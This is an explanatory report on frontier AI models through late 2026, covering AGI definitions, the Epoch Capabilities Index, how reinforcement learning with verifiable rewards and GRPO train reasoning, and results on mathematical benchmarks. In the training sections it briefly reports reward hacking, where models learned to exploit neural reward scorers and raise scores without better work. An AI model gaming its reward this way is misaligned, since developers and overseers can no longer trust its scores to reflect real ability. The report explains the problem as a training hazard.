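# Reasoning, Coding, Tool Use and Autonomous Work in Frontier AI Models, Compared with Earlier Forecasts

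## The abilities cited as evidence of general intelligence

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Almost all of them descend from large language models, programs that learn patterns in a very large body of text and use them to continue the text a user enters. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, wrote essays and passed professional examinations. Its 2026 successors also solve research-level mathematics problems, repair software, read charts and screens, operate other programs and work on one assignment for hours. People cite these abilities more than any others when they claim that AI has reached or is approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do. There is no generally accepted definition of AGI, and models that score well on tests do not always perform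 as well in paid work.

### What a language model is, and how researchers test one

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A neural network computes these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Developers set those parameters in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of web pages, books and program code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers don't specify which facts or skills the model should acquire, but it learns grammar, geography and some arithmetic because they help with prediction. A model fresh from pretraining is awkward to use because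 it may continue a question with more questions, as text on the web often does. In the second stage, developers train the model to answer, first by adjusting it on examples of good responses and then by rewarding it for responses that people prefer or that an automatic check accepts. Many models now take images as well as text.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score near the top and it can no longer separate them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. If the training data contains a benchmark's questions or answers, which is called contamination, a model can reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.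 Even without contamination, developers can inflate a score by training on tasks of the same type. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compared this to teaching a school student to the SAT.

Many newer benchmarks test agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result until it stops. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools, manages the memory and runs the loop. A published score therefore reflects the harness and settings as well as the model, and comparisons between companies often hide differences in harness and settings. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026),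 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

### How a list of skills became the usual evidence

The argument that a model is generally intelligent because it has many different skills took its present form in March 2023, when Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They gave an early version of GPT-4 problems that they thought unlikely to appear in its training data, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises their central evidence as GPT-4's ability to solve novel tasks across mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that it was reasonable to view the model as an early, still incomplete AGI, but they also recorded failures,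 notably in tasks that require planning an answer before starting to write it. Much of the paper consisted of individual demonstrations, which can show that a model is able to do something once but not how often it succeeds. Outsiders also could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so nobody could fully rule out contamination.

Later in 2023, *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. It separated performance (how a system compares with humans at a given task) from generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance). According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system exceeds everyone. An "Emerging" system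 ranks below all of these. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as a Virtuoso in a narrow field. The scale grades what a system achieves, regardless of how. It does not require a system to have a body, and it treats autonomy separately.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports a rating of "Emerging AGI" for the language models of about 2024, whereas *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports "Competent" narrow AI. Both can be right, because a model can be competent at some tasks, such as short essays, and only emerging across the whole range. The rating therefore depends heavily on which tasks are counted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that the framework needs to specify further how human percentiles translate into levels, and that it has no settled procedure for changing the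 levels or the choice of benchmarks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework distinguishes only "narrow" from "general", and they propose five grades of generality.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical measure of general intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its command of them. The measure covers ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%.

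| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
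| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points gained. Long-term storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to favour breadth, and different weights would give a different total from the same results. They also kept economic value out of the definition. Neither programming nor the use of software tools is among the ten abilities, so a model could improve greatly at both with its score barely changing. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to the commercial abilities that dominate the public debate, and it was not meant to predict automation.

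By 2026 some scholars held that AI had already reached general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature. They began with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, and held that a language model had done so in March 2025. They concluded that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Companies have adopted similar language. OpenAI announced the start of an "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported.

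### Does a list of skills add up to generality?

The main objection to the argument from skills is that a language model's abilities need not correlate as a person's do. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute to a common factor, g. An employer can therefore infer from a bar examination pass that a person has abilities the examination did not test. Someone who can analyse a contract can almost certainly also remember next week what a client said today. A language model has trained on far more legal text than any lawyer could read, and it may lack an ability that every trainee has. GPT-5, for example, received full marks in mathematics but zero for long-term storage. On this view, passing more tests adds little evidence of general intelligence, because the model may still fail at tasks that were not tested. Developers also tend to build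 tests out of tasks that are easy to grade, and then train on similar ones.

Chen and colleagues reply that models and people should be compared fairly, without a bias towards the human form of intelligence. People judge one another to be generally intelligent from behaviour, without examining anyone's brain, and no individual is good at everything. A standard that rules out a model because of one gap might also exclude a person with severe amnesia, whom nobody would call unintelligent. Skill at new problems in many unrelated fields is also hard to explain as recall.

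The reply answers the demand for perfection, but it gives less support to the inference from tested to untested abilities. Judging people by their behaviour is safe because every observer knows a great deal about which human abilities tend to occur together. Engineers build language models to reproduce the written products of human thought, so a similarity in writing is weaker evidence that other abilities are similar. Part of the disagreement is also about terms. *Turing cycles* (2026), a response to the Nature comment, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The second term often implies a higher standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's (Gary Marcus's definition in 2022) to outperforming the smartest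 humans at every cognitive skill. Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, is also one of the researchers behind *A Definition of AGI*. Someone could accept the modest claim in Nature and still consider 57% a fair score for GPT-5.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, attributes the remaining weakness to measurement, because existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and few include a robust comparison with people. Other researchers use puzzles that reward learning a new rule on the spot, as in the ARC-AGI series, or measure the length of task that a model can finish alone. They are looking for evidence that adding more exam subjects cannot provide.

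### Combining many benchmarks into one score

Data can partly settle whether abilities are correlated in AI models, as they are in people. The most widely used attempt to summarise them in one number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI likens to an IQ test. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. If a model scores far lower on benchmark B than on benchmark A, B is evidently the harder test, and a model that took only B can then be compared with one that took only A. When enough models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together.

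The formula gives the score that a model should obtain on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. By the same formula, a model with an ECI of 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is saturated at that level, since further improvement in the model would hardly change its score.

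The data don't determine the index's units, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Only differences between values are meaningful. Epoch includes a model if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, and it publishes a 90% interval around each estimate.

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method at Epoch with researchers and funding from Google DeepMind, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledged that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, but theirs accounted for much of the variation in scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the average R² was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. This is some support for a common factor, but less than the R² suggests, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly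 everything. Any abilities that improved over the same years would be strongly correlated, whether or not one depends on another. Abilities that no benchmark tests, such as learning over months, also have no effect on the fit.

The exceptions differ by company. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Similar gaps persisted in 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch also warns that developers can optimise for well-known benchmarks, which can raise a model's index above its actual ability. It finds some evidence that this happens more with open-weight models, whose parameters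 anyone can download.

### The leading models of late 2026, and the course of the index

Three American companies replaced their best models within ten days in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, along with Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which places the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen4-Max between them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in early December. PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65, but it leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting down, it ties with its rivals at 62, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart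 But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists ECI scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 142.3 for o1, the 2024 OpenAI model that made long reasoning before an answer a standard feature. The index is scaled so that GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026 according to Epoch AI's page for the model, or 166 in Lee's analysis. Published scores can differ slightly because Epoch re-estimates the whole index whenever new results arrive, which can change a model's score even if it hasn't been retested. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October, Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* was higher than the trend for reasoning models before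 GPT-6 Astra predicted.

The best score rose by about 48 points in the 44 months from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2, or 13 points a year. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch calculated that the frontier had advanced about 90% faster after April 2024 than before it, and the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 took only 15 months. A single record score is weak evidence of a further acceleration, particularly because the figures come from different editions of the index. When the index launched, Epoch found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Models that score high on the index can still do inadequate work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch's own office to six models, including the two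 at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

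## How models are trained to reason step by step

The models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index are reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can run from a few lines to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers train models to produce it largely by rewarding correct final answers.

### Why written steps help

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. The token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A layer can do many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many the model can do one after another. Suppose a question asks the model to square a number, then square the result, and so on, fifty times in all. Unless there is a shortcut, each squaring needs the previous result, so a model with too few layers can't answer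 immediately. If it writes down each result, that result becomes part of its input, and the model can use all its layers again for the next squaring.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) puts this in mathematical terms. Transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all language models, have a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. If a transformer also stores its numbers at a fixed precision and must answer immediately, it can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which excludes even deciding whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With T steps of chain of thought, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length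 adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds significant power on serial problems. Both results concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may not find that setting.

Users prompted models to reason step by step before developers trained them to do so. In 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, showed that a model solved more problems if the prompt contained a few worked solutions to imitate. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found in the same year that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt could also work. Developers then trained models on worked solutions, but people had to write them, which was slow and tied the models to human methods.

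### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The best documented large example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature that September.

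DeepSeek used the purest version of the method to train an experimental model, R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had only been pretrained, and provided no worked solutions because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separate marked sections. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The answers to a question differed because a model picks its tokens partly at random.

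A program then scored every answer. For mathematics, it compared the final result, which the model had to put in a box, with the known solution. For programming contests, it ran the code against test cases. An answer also earned a reward for following the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit such networks during long training runs.

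The rewards alone don't show how surprising a success is, so the algorithm compares each answer with the others to the same question. The result is the answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group of answers to that question. Suppose that a model writes 8 answers, of which 2 are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of 8 shows that a rare success counts for more than a common one:

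| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Two limits keep the model from changing too much at once. Moving an answer's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value brings no further benefit, and the algorithm deducts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek renewed every 400 training steps. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a mistaken step in a successful answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. But useful steps appear more often in correct answers, so they are reinforced more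 on average, and R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps.

This procedure is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and DeepSeek had introduced it a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method before it, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. This saves the memory the critic would occupy, although developers often sample many more answers per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

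### What the training did to DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's accuracy during training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Average accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's score. The model's responses also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

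Guo and colleagues also reported that the model began to check its work and try alternatives. One intermediate version stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and started again. They presented this as a strategy the model had developed on its own, but writing "Wait" may be more a result of better reasoning than a cause of it. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in a similar way. The model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer before training and about 5.7 times afterwards. Inserting such words into the untrained model's answers by fixed rules did not produce the full benefit of training. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, said it was premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside DeepSeek's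 models.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its answers were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages. It first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next it trained the model on selected good answers, including writing and other general tasks, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the readable examples reduced AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 59.0%, but the later stages raised it to 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general requests, R1 scored 87.6 against 24.7 for R1-Zero. The automatic checks therefore produced most of R1's mathematical ability, while most of its usefulness in conversation came from the other stages. Worked examples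 in the prompt, which had helped models in 2022, consistently made R1's results worse.

### Spending more computation on each problem

Test-time compute is the computation a model does on a problem when someone uses it, rather than during training. A longer chain of thought is the most direct way to increase it. R1 writes more tokens for hard problems than for easy ones, though Guo and colleagues still saw it reason too long about simple questions.

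Developers can also run the model several times on the same problem and take the most common answer. Doing this with 16 answers per AIME problem raised R1-Zero's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%, using 16 times the compute. The method works best when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. A correct answer that appears in 30% of the samples will be chosen if every wrong answer is rarer. But if one wrong answer is more common than the correct one, taking more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

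A reliable check is more powerful than a vote, because one correct attempt is then enough. Programmers can run each candidate program against tests, for example, and keep one that passes. The measure pass@k gives the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

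where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample at all. If 3 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 0.92, although a single attempt succeeds only 30% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues measured how this scales for their trained model on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They limited each attempt to 8,192 tokens, and the model used about 6,500 on average. The estimates in the last column are based on that average.

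| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 6,500 |
| 16 | 40.0% | 104,000 |
| 256 | 61.4% | 1,670,000 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about five percentage points, so every further five points required as many new attempts as all the earlier ones combined. The curve also applies only if someone can recognise the correct answer. In an actual contest nobody can, and a model that had to choose among its own 256 answers would score lower.

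### New ability, or better sampling?

Reinforcement learning of this kind can reward only answers that the model already produces. If all the answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the hardest problems therefore contribute nothing to a model's training, even though it would have most to learn from them. The method may add no ability and only make the model more likely to produce answers it could already produce occasionally.

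*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after training. If training adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the original cannot solve in hundreds of attempts. Trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models also overtook the trained ones in programming and in mathematics with images. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to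 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could plausibly have written them itself, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written solutions of a stronger one, had a different effect. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept solving clearly more problems than its original as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that it had learned methods from DeepSeek-R1.

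A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers have only 1,000 possible values, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of them, and 1,024 guesses would solve about 64%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat the base model it was trained from at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The paper also proves that training favours sound reasoning, even though only the final answer is checked, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does.

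The objection is reasonable for mathematics, but the evidence for it is not decisive. Wen and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning, with some manual checks. Yue and colleagues themselves read the solutions to rarely solved problems. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had answered 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On the harder AIME, the same was true of 5 of 6 clear cases, but both samples are small. Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues still found the crossing there. That result isn't universal, since Wen and colleagues cite a different model that kept its advantage on a programming benchmark.

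Stronger evidence for new ability comes from experiments in which researchers control what the model knows. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model practised writing programs that simulate moving objects, then had to combine skills it had not seen together, such as a moving box and gravity. Its success rate on these combinations rose from almost zero before training to 60–70% afterwards. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on smaller puzzles carried over to larger ones and to expressions with unfamiliar structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins mathematics problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs solved 69.4% of three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

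Models combine familiar skills more easily than they find new kinds of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, success stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics. Training raised accuracy on one type of geometry problem by almost 70 percentage points from a base of 13%, but accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. The models in *OMEGA* were also worse at combining skills than the programming model in *RL Grokking Recipe*. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes this difference to the tasks, since a programmer can often merge two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

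Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that both camps can be right because they study models in different starting conditions. If a model already finds complete solutions occasionally, training makes them more frequent, as Yue and colleagues observed. If it has mastered every component skill but almost never combines them, training can teach the combination, provided that at least a few complete solutions occur. If it lacks a component skill, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions that could perform every component reliably did not improve at all, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked combinations was enough to start substantial progress. Qu's tasks were artificial, but Cai and colleagues had consistent results on real mathematics when they gave models a teacher's solutions to a few problems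 near the limit of their ability before each round of reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it by 0.5 points.

In many cases, the training seems to change a small number of important decisions. Zhang and colleagues had an untrained model write answers, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the untrained model's. Substitutions at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained one always did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, which supports the view that training reduces variety somewhat. Because everything written after a substitution built on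 the new token, a few substitutions could still change a whole solution, and the mixture's answers were almost twice as long as the untrained model's.

These findings do not establish what happens in frontier models. Wen and colleagues note that most studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because training is expensive, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model surpass the one it was trained from. The distinction also matters less in practice than in theory. A model that finds a proof once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who would have to read all 256, so training it to succeed half the time gives that person a new capability.

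### Tasks without an automatic check

Mathematics and programming gained most from this training because a program can easily check millions of answers, with little room for dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes part of GRPO's success to its focus on such tasks. Writing has no comparable check. Developers can train a second model to predict which of two essays people would prefer, but the first model may then learn to raise its score without writing better, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen, so it used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Checks must also be fast. Tests can verify a repair to a large program, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such work, and R1 barely improved on DeepSeek-V3 in this area.

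Most of the 2026 work on this problem replaces a single overall judgment with a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a grader can assess one at a time. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) applies this to building web applications. Its requirements cover both the page when it first loads, such as whether a button is present, and how the page responds to clicks and typing. Many different programs can satisfy the same list, so the method doesn't force the model towards one solution. Rubrics can also improve training on checkable problems, for instance by penalising bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics did better than using either alone.

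A rubric makes the judgment more precise, but a person or a model still has to make it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that scoring each answer separately against fixed criteria is still open to reward hacking, and proposes comparing answers in pairs, using criteria adapted to those answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) instead has models learn to reason from demonstrations.

*SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of the model's reasoning, without using labels or preferences. Its model's score on WildBench, a collection of open-ended requests, rose from 29.91 to 40.26. That gain is substantial, but a language model scores the WildBench responses, so it is weaker evidence than a higher score on the AIME. Developers who train on open-ended tasks need a judge that the model can't exploit during training and another reliable judge to establish whether the training worked.

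## What reasoning models can solve, and whether they reason

In July 2025, experimental reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard in a mathematics competition for school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Throughout this period, critics argued that the models imitate reasoning from their training data and fail when a problem is unfamiliar or long. The best evidence against this view is results on problems with no published solution, if someone has checked them.

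### From Olympiad problems to open ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives students nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. At the 2025 contest, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and earned 35 of the 42 points, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's. According to todayheadline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, IMO president Gregor Dolinar said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much compute they used and whether people had helped. Such models also often write several solutions and submit the best, which students cannot do. Still, the unreleased models were far ahead of released ones. In a parallel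 test by the site MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and two others produced no complete solutions.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses harder problems with definite answers that a program can check. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, the research-level set, when Epoch launched it with 50 problems in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and kept 43 in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Faulty problems may have lowered the 2025 models' scores, but they can't explain most of the gap. A more serious reservation is that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct derivation. OpenAI also funded the creation of the original FrontierMath, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* discloses.

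*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids these difficulties by using problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. For the benchmark, he selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found them. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they don't have to trust the model's argument. Each model gets one attempt per problem, without internet access, and can spend at most $300 and 72 hours on it.

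GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists with their costs:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
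| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were cheap, but all 172 attempts on the other problems failed. Epoch spent over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The models may also be more capable than these results suggest, because they had to use Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

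By 29 October, Epoch AI had counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### How far others have checked the 2026 results

Earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI's researchers had falsely claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead found published solutions missing from Bloom's catalogue, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

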